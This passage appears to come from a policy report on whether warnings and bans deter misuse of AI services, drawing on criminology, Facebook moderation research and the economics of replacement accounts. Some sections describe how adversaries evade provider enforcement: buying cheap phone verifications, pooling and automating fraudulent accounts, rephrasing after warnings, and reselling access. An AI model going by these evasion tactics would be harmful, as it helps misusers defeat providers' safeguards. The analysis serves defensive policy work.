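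Early enforcement would usually raise the chance that detected misuse is punished, and this is the step for which criminology offers the least support. Nagin writes that the evidence that certainty deters is almost entirely about the risk of apprehension. The research does not establish whether making punishment mandatory after an arrest deters anyone. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), likewise found no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely.

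But an arrest can do much of its harm before any court is involved, because friends and family disapprove and the person may lose a job or a reputation. Nagin suggests that these informal consequences may explain why apprehension matters so much to deterrence. A classifier that silently flags an anonymous account has no such consequences. Detection without a sanction can therefore hardly deter misuse of an AI service, and the sanction may matter more there than in criminal justice. So the provider probably has to respond to the misuse it detects, though a warning might be enough.

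Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, reject ranking certainty above severity. If the chance of arrest is 40 percent, the chance of conviction after arrest is 50 percent and the average sentence is ten years, the expected sentence is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years. If any of the three is zero, the expected sentence is also zero. They argue that certainty and severity cannot replace each other, and that studies estimating a separate effect for each have misread the theory.

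They examined 39 analyses in 33 published studies. Of the 24 analyses that multiplied certainty by severity, 15 found that severity deterred crime, while those that added the two almost never did. They then reanalyzed 1970 data from about 30 American states. In a model that weighted each factor separately, severity mattered for robbery and burglary but not for larceny, for which expected punishment was very low in every state, averaging about three days.

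There are good reasons to distrust statistics of this kind. Durlauf and Nagin note that crime affects punishment just as punishment affects crime, and early studies of state crime rates did not convincingly separate the two effects. Errors in counting crimes can also create a false link between crime and punishment, because the same count is used to measure both. Mendes and McDonald tried to correct for the shared count and their main result held, but the correction doesn't show that punishment caused the difference in crime.

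Their arithmetic is still sound, and it fits Nagin's condition that the consequence be distasteful. It also explains why severity can look unimportant. Doubling a $20 penalty adds $1 to the expected cost when the chance of punishment is 5 percent, and $10 when it is 50 percent.

The effect of a harsher penalty also depends on how severe the penalty already is. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that short sentences deter crime, but that adding years to a long sentence deters little or no more. The studies that found weak effects mostly looked at increases to long sentences. Losing an account is a far lighter penalty than even a night in jail, so raising the cost of a ban from $20 to $200 might deter more than raising a sentence from 20 years to 25.

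### Speed and the Hawaii programme

Theory gives no clear prediction about speed. People would rather pay a fine later, so a faster fine should hurt more. But as Nagin observes, someone facing another kind of unpleasant punishment may prefer to get it over with.

Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, began the best-known attempt to deter people through swift punishment. Probation officers there had often waited for as many as ten missed or failed drug tests before telling the court. They had also scheduled tests weeks ahead, so people could pass by not taking drugs for a few days. Even so, a fifth of the tests came back positive, and another tenth of those due for testing did not turn up.

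Alm's programme, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), replaced this tolerance with small, fast penalties. A judge first warned each person in open court that every violation would mean a brief stay in jail. The person then phoned a hotline every morning to learn whether they had a drug test that day. Tests were random and came at least once a week for the first two months. Anyone who failed went before the judge, usually within 72 hours, and then briefly to jail.

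The HOPE probation programme is the closest parallel in criminal justice to what advocates of early enforcement want, because it punishes violations such as missed appointments, which do little harm by themselves. In a randomised trial with 493 people, described by Roodman, 13 percent of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive after a year, against 46 percent under ordinary probation. Arrests for new crimes fell by more than half. People in HOPE also spent about half as many days in jail or prison, although the programme was quicker to send them there.

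Over 76 months the gap in arrests shrank to five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. However, 13 percent of the HOPE group had returned to prison by then, against 27 percent of the comparison group. Both comparisons probably understate HOPE's effect, since 30 percent of those assigned to HOPE missed the hearing that would have enrolled them, and 35 percent of the comparison group later joined the programme.

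The US Department of Justice then funded trials elsewhere. Four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas adopted the model, as did a city in Delaware under the name Decide Your Time. The share of people arrested for new crimes differed from that under ordinary probation by much less than in Hawaii:

| Trial | People | Follow-up | Arrested, swift sanctions | Arrested, ordinary probation |
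|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 493 | 12 months | 21% | 47% |
| Four mainland counties | 1,504 | 650 days | 40% | 44% |
| Delaware | 384 | 18 months | 53% | 56% |

In the four counties, the programme may have reduced arrests slightly, from 0.83 per person to 0.70. Convictions did not fall, with 28 percent of people on the programme convicted, against 26 percent of the rest. In both trials, people on the programme appear to have broken the terms of their probation, or had it revoked, somewhat more often.

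Poor execution does not obviously explain the later trials' results. All four counties struggled to hold hearings within three days, but most were held within a week, and sanctions generally followed soon after. Mark Kleiman, who had helped to evaluate HOPE in Hawaii, blamed a design too rigid to suit local conditions. Alm blamed departures from his model, and also said that HOPE had always combined sanctions with drug treatment and help with changing behaviour. But the later trials offered help too. In Texas, for example, 127 of 371 people received drug treatment.

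Roodman found no agreement on the reason. He concluded that swift and certain punishment can change behaviour where violations are easy to detect, but may work mainly alongside rewards and treatment.

A provider can easily match HOPE's speed, and OpenAI already cuts off some individual users immediately. It is less clear whether users can connect the ban with the violation, especially if the provider gives no specific reason. Speed is useful even if it does not deter anyone, because a ban that comes three weeks after a user generates a phishing template cannot disrupt a two-week campaign.

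### How people judge the risk

People respond to the risk they believe they face. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), which reviews research on these beliefs, ranks perceived certainty first among the influences on behaviour, followed by speed and then severity, but finds that the effects are usually weak. In a 1993 study of drug laws, for example, differences in perceived risk accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

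The best support for the claim that tolerance emboldens people is that their beliefs about the risk of punishment can change with experience. Suppose a new user thinks each violation has a 40 percent chance of being punished, and holds this belief as firmly as someone who has seen four punishments in ten violations. After four unpunished violations, the user's estimate drops to 4/14, or about 29 percent. After 90 such violations in total, it is 4 percent.

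The timing of a sanction therefore makes a large difference in this simple model. A ban for the first violation raises a new user's estimate from 40 percent to 45 percent. The same ban after 90 unpunished violations raises it from 4 percent to 5 percent, because an experienced violator has so much evidence that the provider does nothing that one ban barely changes the estimate.

Perceived risk may also stop deterring people once it is low enough. Tyler cites an estimate that a risk below about 30 percent has little or no effect on behaviour. If that figure applied here, the perceived risk would do little or nothing to deter the new user after the fourth unpunished violation.

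Something similar seems to have happened in the UK. In October 1967, amid heavy publicity, it became a crime there to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on the roads fell noticeably, most of all on weekend nights, when people were most likely to drive drunk. Within a few years the gain had largely disappeared. H. Laurence Ross, whose research Roodman reviews, suggested that the publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being caught, and that they then learned how low it was. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every 2 million miles driven.

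In 1975, the police chief in Cheshire tried to increase drink-drivers' chance of being caught by ordering a breath test after every accident and traffic offence. Accidents apparently fell, especially at night, but motoring groups and local politicians protested. The effort lasted only a month, and its effect soon faded.

Drivers needed years to learn the true risk, but someone probing a model's safeguards gets an answer in seconds and can try again immediately. A provider that announces strict enforcement but doesn't carry it out could probably fool them for a few days at most.

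Not all of the evidence supports this account. *Arrested Development*, a criminology article, reports that several studies tested whether people's beliefs about the risk of punishment match the actual risk, and none found any connection. If so, a provider could raise its ban rate substantially without anyone noticing. The article quotes Nagin's earlier warning that a policy cannot deter unless it can change what people believe.

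These findings may be compatible. Most people in a city have no direct experience of how often the police catch car thieves, and may never hear that the rate has changed. A user who keeps sending violating requests learns how often the provider responds to them, but not how it treats other people. Anthropic publishes ban totals, but a reader can't work out the chance of being banned without also knowing how many accounts broke the rules. This makes it hard for a provider to deter many users by banning a few, so most of the deterrence has to come from the notices that individual users receive.

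### State groups, criminal businesses and novices

The programmes that worked best had control over people that an AI provider lacks. Roodman stresses that the probationers in New Jersey and Hawaii had temporarily lost some of their rights and that their violations were easy to detect. The authorities also knew who they were, so a probationer who missed a drug test could not return under another name.

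State groups are probably the hardest to deter. A ban does little harm to the individual hacker, since the employer pays for the next account and the salary continues. None of the studies above included government hackers. The closest topic in Tyler's review is terrorism, where he found that traditional deterrence is ineffective because people aren't usually driven by costs and benefits. That finding is a poor match for salaried staff, who can be as calculating as anyone else.

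A better clue comes from GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation, which used each detection of its malware as feedback. A higher chance of a ban might similarly lead such a group to hide its accounts more carefully rather than reconsider its aims.

Criminal businesses fit Becker's model much better. They want money, and Tyler lists economically motivated crimes such as burglary among those that deterrence can affect. But businesses also have large gains to weigh against a ban. Losing a $20 account would not have made the studio behind the deceptive dating apps close.

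Regular bans may even become a routine business expense. *A Fine Is a Price*, a paper Tyler mentions, suggests that a penalty can weaken people's moral reasons for keeping a rule. A criminal business presumably has few such reasons to begin with, so the provider has to make bans expensive enough to deter it.

Curious novices, at the other extreme, gain little from a violation, and many have one account that they also use for work or study. They have seen few violations go unpunished, so a warning gives them new information. Tyler reports that people obey rules more readily when they consider the authority legitimate, and that legitimacy depends largely on fair procedures, such as explaining a decision and listening to the other side. A short notice that explains what went wrong might therefore deter a curious student even if it carries little threat. Hjalmarsson's findings on young men are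 a reason not to expect much from heavier penalties.

Deterrence seems most likely to matter for a person who has a criminal aim but not yet the skill to profit from it. Someone with a 2 percent chance of making $1,000 from phishing has an expected gain of $20. If they also rely on the account for study and would pay $50 to keep it, a 50 percent chance of a ban gives them an expected loss of $25, which is enough to deter a risk-neutral person. If practice raises their chance of success to 10 percent, their expected gain rises to $100 and the same risk of a ban no longer deters them.

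## Does punishing minor offences prevent serious ones?

Banning a user over a phishing template may prevent the next template, but the argument for early enforcement depends on it also preventing the more serious harm providers fear, such as the same user later breaking into a network or running a fraud. Police departments have argued for four decades about whether acting on small offences prevents large ones. Meta, which owns Facebook, has had to decide a similar question for its own users and has changed its approach more than once.

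### What Kelling and Wilson claimed

The closest precedent is the broken windows theory of policing. Kelling and Wilson (1982) argued in *Broken Windows* that if nobody repairs a broken window, people will soon break the others, because the damage signals that no one cares. They described a demonstration by the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, who left one car without licence plates in the Bronx and a similar car in Palo Alto, California. People stripped the Bronx car within a day. The Palo Alto car sat untouched for more than a week, until Zimbardo hit it with a sledgehammer. Passers-by then joined in and wrecked it within a few hours.

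In Kelling and Wilson's theory, minor disorder leads to serious crime by weakening the informal control that keeps a neighbourhood safe. Public drinking, aggressive begging and rowdy teenagers make residents afraid, so they go out less, avoid each other and stop stepping in when someone misbehaves. Some move away. Robbers then take advantage. A thief may reason that if the locals can't stop a beggar from bothering people, they are unlikely to call the police about a mugging. People often take the theory to mean instead that punishing petty offenders stops them from becoming serious ones.

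In the broken windows theory, the mugger is usually someone other than the beggar, drawn by what the beggar's presence suggests about the street. Early enforcement of AI rules rests on a different claim, that the *same user* moves from phishing templates to break-ins. Strong evidence for broken windows would therefore not establish that claim.

Kelling and Wilson's explanation also requires a public place. ChatGPT users can't see each other's requests, so tolerating a phishing template doesn't frighten anyone or weaken informal control. The closest equivalent to a street is a forum or Telegram channel where malicious users trade tips. A provider's reputation for leniency could spread there and plausibly attract worse users, but not through the fear and withdrawal on which their explanation depends.

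They weren't calling for mass arrests either. Their article grew out of an experiment with police foot patrols in Newark, New Jersey. Crime did not fall, though residents felt safer. The officer Kelling accompanied mostly enforced unwritten rules that the regulars accepted. Drunks could sit on the front steps but not lie down, and bottles had to stay in paper bags.

### What disorder policing achieved

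Researchers still disagree about whether disorder causes serious crime. Wesley Skogan linked the two in data from 40 neighbourhoods. Bernard Harcourt removed several neighbourhoods where the link was very strong and found no link in the rest. Critics replied that removing the neighbourhoods where the link was weakest would have strengthened the overall result. In Chicago, Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush recorded disorder street by street. Once they accounted for poverty, racial composition and residents' willingness to look out for each other, they found no significant relation between disorder and any serious crime except robbery.

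New York is the best-known case. Its arrest rate for misdemeanours (minor crimes) rose by 55 percent between 1993 and 2013, while violent crime fell by about 72 percent. But the police introduced other reforms in the same period, and the economy improved. Estimates of how much the arrests contributed to the fall in violent crime range from a lot to nothing.

Comparisons between similar places are more informative. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, gathered 56 studies containing 59 separate tests, 12 of them randomised experiments. Each test compared places where the police tackled disorder with places where they carried on as usual. For the 54 tests with enough data, Braga and colleagues calculated a ratio:

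RIRR = (a × d) / (b × c)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of crimes in the treated area before and after the programme, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for the comparison area. If both areas start with 100 crimes, and the treated area falls to 80 while the comparison area stays at 100, the ratio is (100 × 100) / (80 × 100) = 1.25, although crime in the treated area fell by 20 percent.

The headline result was an average ratio of 1.26, which Braga and colleagues describe as a 26 percent reduction. By their own formula, treated areas had about 21 percent fewer crimes than they would have had if crime there had changed as it did in the comparison areas. The table below converts their other results the same way.

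| Approach | Tests | Log of RIRR | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disorder policing | 54 | 0.233 | 21% |
| Problem-solving, all places | 35 | 0.286 | 25% |
| Problem-solving at hot spots | 22 | 0.368 | 31% |
| Problem-solving in larger areas | 13 | 0.166 | 15% |
| Aggressive order maintenance, all places | 19 | 0.090 | 9%, not significant |
| Aggressive order maintenance at hot spots | 4 | 0.175 | 16%, not significant |
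| Aggressive order maintenance in larger areas | 15 | 0.092 | 9%, not significant |

Problem-solving means the police work with residents and city agencies to find out why a place attracts trouble, and then change the place. In one randomised experiment in San Diego, the city required the managers of troubled apartment blocks to deal with disorder there, and crime fell by 60 percent. Aggressive order maintenance means stopping, fining and arresting more people for minor offences, which is much closer to sanctioning a user for a phishing template.

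Aggressive order maintenance may still reduce crime, despite its weak result. The margin of error runs from 23 percent fewer crimes to 8 percent more, and overlaps with the range for problem-solving. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the police used problem-solving mostly at hot spots and aggressive enforcement mostly across whole districts. Still, problem-solving did better in both settings, and the case for punishing individuals is clearly weaker.

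Braga and colleagues did not set out to test the broken windows theory. Very few of the evaluations measured the steps the theory proposes between reducing disorder and reducing crime, and those that did found little sign that reducing disorder made residents less afraid or more willing to intervene. Braga and colleagues think the programmes probably worked by removing opportunities for crime, which is closer to denial than to deterrence.

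### Dropping minor charges in Suffolk County

Changes in neighbourhood crime rates can't show how punishment affects the person who receives it. Agan, Doleac and Harvey studied this effect in *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021), using 67,060 cases from 2004 to 2018 in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. The defendants faced only nonviolent misdemeanour charges, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct, drug possession and motoring offences. Prosecutors dropped about a fifth of these cases on the first day.

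Prosecutors consider things like age and past convictions when deciding which cases to drop, so simply comparing defendants whose cases were dropped with those who were prosecuted would mislead. Agan and colleagues used the assignment of prosecutors in place of a randomised experiment. Supervisors sent prosecutors to courtrooms according to who was available, and prosecutors did not choose their cases, so whether a defendant got a lenient one was close to a matter of luck. The share of cases dropped differed by 17 percentage points between the strictest and the most lenient prosecutors.

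The method measures the effect on marginal defendants, whose cases a lenient prosecutor would drop and a strict one would pursue. They made up about a tenth of the sample. Dropping the case cut their chance of facing a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, from roughly 55 to 26 percent. The difference lasted for at least six years.

A change of policy gave similar results. Rachael Rollins became district attorney in January 2019 after promising not to prosecute most nonviolent misdemeanours, and the share of these cases that prosecutors dropped rose by about 6 percentage points. Defendants whose cases were dropped because of the change were again much less likely to face new complaints within a year, and reported crime does not seem to have risen.

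The main weakness is that the prosecutor's name was missing from 67 percent of the eligible cases, so Agan and colleagues had to leave those cases out of their main analysis. They tried several ways of filling the gaps, and the result barely changed.

The most likely explanation is the criminal record. In Massachusetts, a case that reaches a formal reading of the charges leaves an entry in a statewide database, which some employers can check even if the court never convicts. Only about a quarter of the prosecuted cases ended in a conviction, so the entry was often the most lasting penalty. A record can make it harder to find work, and someone who already has one has less to lose from offending again.

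The results fit this explanation. Among defendants with no previous record, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new complaint by 81 percent. For those who already had a record, the estimates were too imprecise to show any effect, and some pointed towards more offending. The difference also appeared within three months, while a typical prosecution took about six. Police may be quicker to charge someone whose record they can see, which would exaggerate the effect, but the reductions were largest for offences where officers have little choice about making an arrest, so people's behaviour probably changed too.

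An account ban leaves no such record for employers or police to see. So the Suffolk County findings don't show that banning people for phishing templates will double their misuse of AI models.

Account bans could have a weaker version of the same effect. A student with two years of coursework in an account has a reason to behave, and loses that reason when the provider closes the account. Bans would also resemble criminal records if they followed people from one provider to another, for example if providers tied them to identity documents and shared lists of banned users. Advocates of early enforcement might welcome these harsher bans, but such bans would also recreate the conditions under which punishment seems to have backfired in Suffolk County.

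The police had already caught the defendants whose cases prosecutors dropped, and the courts had summoned or held them. The nearest equivalent for a provider is to detect a breach and tell the user about it without banning them. The Suffolk County results support that sort of restraint, but they don't show what would have happened if the police had ignored the offences.

### Warnings and strikes on Facebook

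Facebook resembles an AI service more than a city street does, since it relies on classifiers and deals with people it never meets. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, West and Cheng, who worked at Meta, studied what people did after Facebook acted on a comment that seemed to threaten or incite violence. They used 412 million comments posted by 1.3 million American adults in the summer of 2022.

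Facebook's classifier gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment unless a reader chooses to view all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the commenter, and it also blocks commenters with a recent violation from posting for a day. Comments that score just below and just above a threshold are almost the same, yet Facebook treats them differently. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore compare the people who wrote them almost as if Facebook had chosen by lottery which comments to act on.

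Deleting a comment and warning the person who wrote it reduced later rule-breaking. Among people without a recent violation, those whose comments fell just short of deletion had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the following week. Deletion lowered that figure by 0.12, or about half. Rule-breaking was still lower after four weeks. People also commented less at first, but that effect faded, so they seem to have resumed commenting while breaking fewer rules. Repeat offenders responded about as strongly, although the estimates for them are less certain.

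Hiding a comment, which came without a warning, made no significant difference. This fits the earlier point that a sanction cannot deter people who don't know about it. The comparison with deletion is imperfect because Facebook hides milder comments than it deletes, and hiding might have had more effect on worse comments.

Deleting a comment also reduced rule-breaking by *other* people in short discussions of up to 20 comments. Fear of punishment can't explain this, because they received no warning and could not see that Facebook had deleted anything. Presumably there was less to provoke them. Of the online evidence, this is the closest to the effect of repairing a broken window, and it has no counterpart in a private conversation with an AI model.

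The study's biggest limitation for AI providers is that it measured rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook's systems caught, so a user who learned to word threats more cautiously would look the same as one who stopped making them. Most people who lose their temper on Facebook probably don't change their wording to avoid detection, but an adversary probing a model's safeguards does, and a provider could mistake successful evasion for better behaviour. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also did not examine whether deletion kept anyone from going on to more serious offences.

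*How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023) announced that Meta would be slower to impose long penalties, such as 30-day bans on posting. People with a few minor violations would get warnings and explanations, and restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation. Meta would still remove the offending posts, and would still act immediately on terrorism, child exploitation and other grave violations.

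Bickert, then Meta's vice president of content policy, based the change partly on a finding that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes (violations counted against an account) did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. She took this as a sign that most people respond well to a warning. That may be true, but Meta gave no figure for similar users who received no warning, many of whom might have stopped anyway. The estimate by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues is a better guide to the effect of a warning.

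The 80 percent figure is more useful for judging the harm a harsh policy would do. If AI users behaved the same way and a provider banned 1,000 people for a first minor breach, about 800 of them would not have broken the rules again within two months if they had only been warned. Some of the other 200 would just have made another small mistake.

Meta later let users erase a first strike by completing a short educational programme, and found that those who did became less likely to break the same rule again. These users were probably more willing to follow the rules in the first place, so the programme may explain only part of the improvement.

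Bickert explained that the long posting bans had also, unexpectedly, made it harder for Meta to spot patterns of violation and had sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. Users couldn't collect strikes while they were banned from posting, so Meta took longer to recognise persistent offenders when it penalised them heavily early on.

One weakness of a tolerant strike system is that old violations may stop counting. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company ignores most violations more than 90 days old. A user who broke a minor rule every 16 days would never have more than six recent violations, and so might never reach the seventh. That hardly matters when the offender is someone with a temper, but a patient adversary could plan around the 90-day limit.

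### What happened when Meta eased off

In January 2025, Meta relaxed its enforcement against less severe violations. It would rely more on users' reports before acting on them, while keeping its automated searches for illegal and high-severity content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the US fell by half, and the prevalence of most kinds of violating content, roughly its share of what people see, barely changed. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent.

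Later figures are hard to interpret. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook reached 0.19–0.20 percent by the third quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.15–0.16 percent in the fourth, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the third-quarter increase largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. If so, part of the apparent sharp rise after the change of policy came from a change in how prevalence was measured. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, Meta again described prevalence as consistent.

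The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a much more negative conclusion from comments aimed at American lawmakers. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that, by the group's count, targeted expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after Meta reduced moderation, while bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported Meta's reply that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent during 2025.

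Both could be right. Abuse concentrated on a few hundred politicians can multiply without changing an average across everything people see on Facebook. Political anger may also have grown for reasons unrelated to Meta. Neither set of figures tracks individual users, so they can't show whether people who got away with an insult in 2025 went on to make threats in 2026.

### What carries over to AI providers

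The Facebook results are the best evidence that light enforcement changes behaviour online, and they support telling people about the enforcement. A quick warning might deter an ordinary user who asks for a phishing template out of curiosity nearly as well as a ban would. A provider that wants to deter such users has little to gain from heavier penalties for a first minor breach.

The policing studies suggest focusing on places as well as people. On an AI service, the equivalent of a crime hot spot might be a reseller that hardly checks its customers, or a sign-up process that lets one person open 16 organisations, as the Iranian spyware operator did. A provider that closes such a gap makes misuse harder for everyone who would have used it, without having to guess which of them would have become dangerous.

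Committed adversaries may respond to a warning by evading detection instead of stopping. A student who is told why the provider objected learns the rule, but an intruder who gets the same message learns what the classifier catches and can rephrase the next request. A more specific explanation helps both of them more.

Very little of the evidence in this section concerns committed adversaries. The repeat offenders in the Facebook study had one recent violation, and Suffolk County's defendants faced charges like shoplifting. Meta does deal with organised adversaries, and in March 2026 it reported removing 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. It also observed that these operations had grown more sophisticated and industrial. The scams might have grown faster without the removals, but it is hard to see much sign of deterrence.

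AI providers could test the effect on their own users with the Facebook method. If a classifier score above some threshold triggers a warning, they could use the scores they already have to compare users just above the threshold with users just below it. They would count how many people in each group later committed a serious offence, rather than how many repeated the same kind of breach. No provider appears to have published such a comparison. Even a very large one might include too few capability-building adversaries to measure the effect on them, and providers would lose track of any who switched accounts.

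## What a ban costs a user who can open another account

A ban closes an account, but the user may have another one ready. Unless they kept something valuable in the old account, the ban costs them no more than the price of a replacement. The $20 used above to illustrate Becker's model was hypothetical, and real prices are often lower. Some adversaries also get somebody else to pay for their accounts.

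### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how cooperation changes when people can change their names freely. One of its examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also expelled her, and then to a third group.

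In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If names are permanent, people can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If people can change names freely, this fails, because a cheat can take the 2 points and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

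Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players at first. A cheat who returns under a new name then goes through this again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. The loss is α / (2 − α) of the gains from cooperation, where α is the share of players who leave and are replaced in each round. If a tenth leave each round, the loss is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5 percent, and genuine newcomers bear most of it.

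An AI provider could impose dues by giving new accounts lower usage limits or stricter filters. It could also charge an entry fee, but Friedman and Resnick show why a single fee cannot suit everyone. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so honest play is worth about 10 points, and cheating once gains 1 extra point. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor player and 0.01 points to a rich one. A $1 fee is enough to deter the poor player from cheating, and a fee above $10 keeps them out altogether, but deterring the rich player takes $100. For an AI provider, the poor player might be a student and the rich one a state hacking group.

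### What a new account sells for

Many online services try to limit fake accounts by sending a code to a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index, launched in December 2025, of what vendors charge to get fake accounts past this check on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

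The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms covered and gives about 50 cents as the typical price of a verification. Verification is only one step in signing up, and a purchased one may not work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. An account with paid access to an AI model also needs a means of payment.

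When a new account comes with free credit, the credit can be worth more than the account costs to open. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that some sellers register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API customers. A provider that withheld such credit until it had checked the customer would raise the cost of replacing an account without banning anyone.

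### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an adversary needs 10,000 requests for a campaign, of which 500 are plainly harmful and the other 9,500 break the rules only in minor ways. The provider detects 2 percent of the requests it chooses to act on and closes the account each time. A new account costs $5. The adversary's expected bill is

cost = n × d × k × r

where *n* is the number of requests the provider is willing to act on, *d* is the chance of detecting each one, *k* is the number of accounts it closes per detection and *r* is the price of a replacement.

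If the provider acts only on the harmful requests, the adversary loses 500 × 0.02 = 10 accounts, which cost $50 to replace. If it acts on every request, the adversary loses 200 accounts and pays $1,000. Early enforcement therefore makes the campaign 20 times as expensive, though $1,000 may still be a small sum to the people running it.

The provider could instead close every account it can link to the one it caught. If each detection removes 20 accounts, acting only on the harmful requests also costs the adversary $1,000. An identity check that raised the price of an account from $5 to $200 would cost the adversary even more.

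| Accounts closed per detection | Price of an account | Cost if the provider acts on 500 harmful requests | Cost if it acts on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $50 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $5 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $200 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| 20 | $200 | $40,000 | $800,000 |

Early enforcement raises an adversary's costs in proportion to the price of a replacement account. If each detection closes one account, acting on minor requests costs the adversary an extra $950 when an account costs $5, and $38,000 when it costs $200. A provider that punishes minor misuse but lets anyone sign up again for a few dollars gains little.

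Replacing a banned account also takes time. An account lasts an average of 50 requests of the kind the provider acts on. If it takes an hour to get a new account working, the adversary loses 10 hours when the provider acts only on harmful requests and 200 hours when it acts on everything. That might make a novice working alone give up, even if the money would not, but it would hardly affect a group that has automated the process.

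The most doubtful assumption is that the provider detects minor and harmful requests equally often, because a mild phishing template could just as well be the trainer's mock email. If the provider could confirm only 0.1 percent of the minor requests as misuse, early enforcement would close about 10 additional accounts instead of 190 and raise the user's bill from $50 to about $100.

The example also assumes that the adversary's behaviour stays the same. A real adversary might send the minor requests to another company's model, keep accounts separate so that the provider cannot link them, or use one account at a time, leaving no others to close. The detection rate could fall as the adversary learns or rise as the provider learns. The example also leaves out legitimate users banned by mistake and would-be adversaries who hear about the bans and decide not to start.

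### What adversaries did after bans

The largest documented case of account replacement involves Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba ran a campaign of illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting one model's answers to train another. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

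The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. At the invented price of $5, replacing the first pool would have cost about $25,000, or less than two hundredths of a cent for each of the 151 million exchanges. Even at $200 an account, the cost would have been about $1 million, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily afford to spend on data that might help it build better models.

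The ban was probably worthwhile, since it forced the operators to use their reserve, and Anthropic may have learned something from where the traffic went. But it is a poor example of deterrence, because the operators had evidently prepared for a ban and carried on after it.

Other Chinese laboratories also continued their campaigns after Anthropic banned accounts and publicly named the laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. In its September report, Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July.

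These figures do not prove that enforcement failed, because Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime, the figures cover different periods, and its newer models may have been more tempting to copy. The campaigns might also have been larger without the bans. But a laboratory cannot change its name as easily as its account, and if public exposure had deterred these two, their traffic would probably have fallen rather than grown many times over.

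State-linked hackers have also prepared for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group linked to China, UNC6201, that tried to use software that registers premium AI accounts automatically. Another, UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used tools that pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Automation removes most of the lost time counted above, and pooling leaves a user with accounts at the other companies when one company bans them.

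A similar plan appears in an influence operator's own work report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to staff of a Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The users asked ChatGPT to edit work reports, including one about running fake personas on Facebook that recommended creating backup accounts.

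The plan shows what some professionals do when they expect to be caught, though it concerned Facebook and doesn't show how the group would have responded to a ban from ChatGPT. The group thought enforcement was likely enough to plan for. According to deterrence theory, that should have discouraged them, but they treated enforcement as a practical problem.

### Resellers and stolen keys

Many people who use AI models without permission never open an account with the provider, but buy access from a reseller that forwards their requests through its own accounts. Qian reports that Chinese resellers typically charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, and that the supply chain behind them can replace a banned account within hours. A banned user who turns to a reseller may therefore pay less than before.

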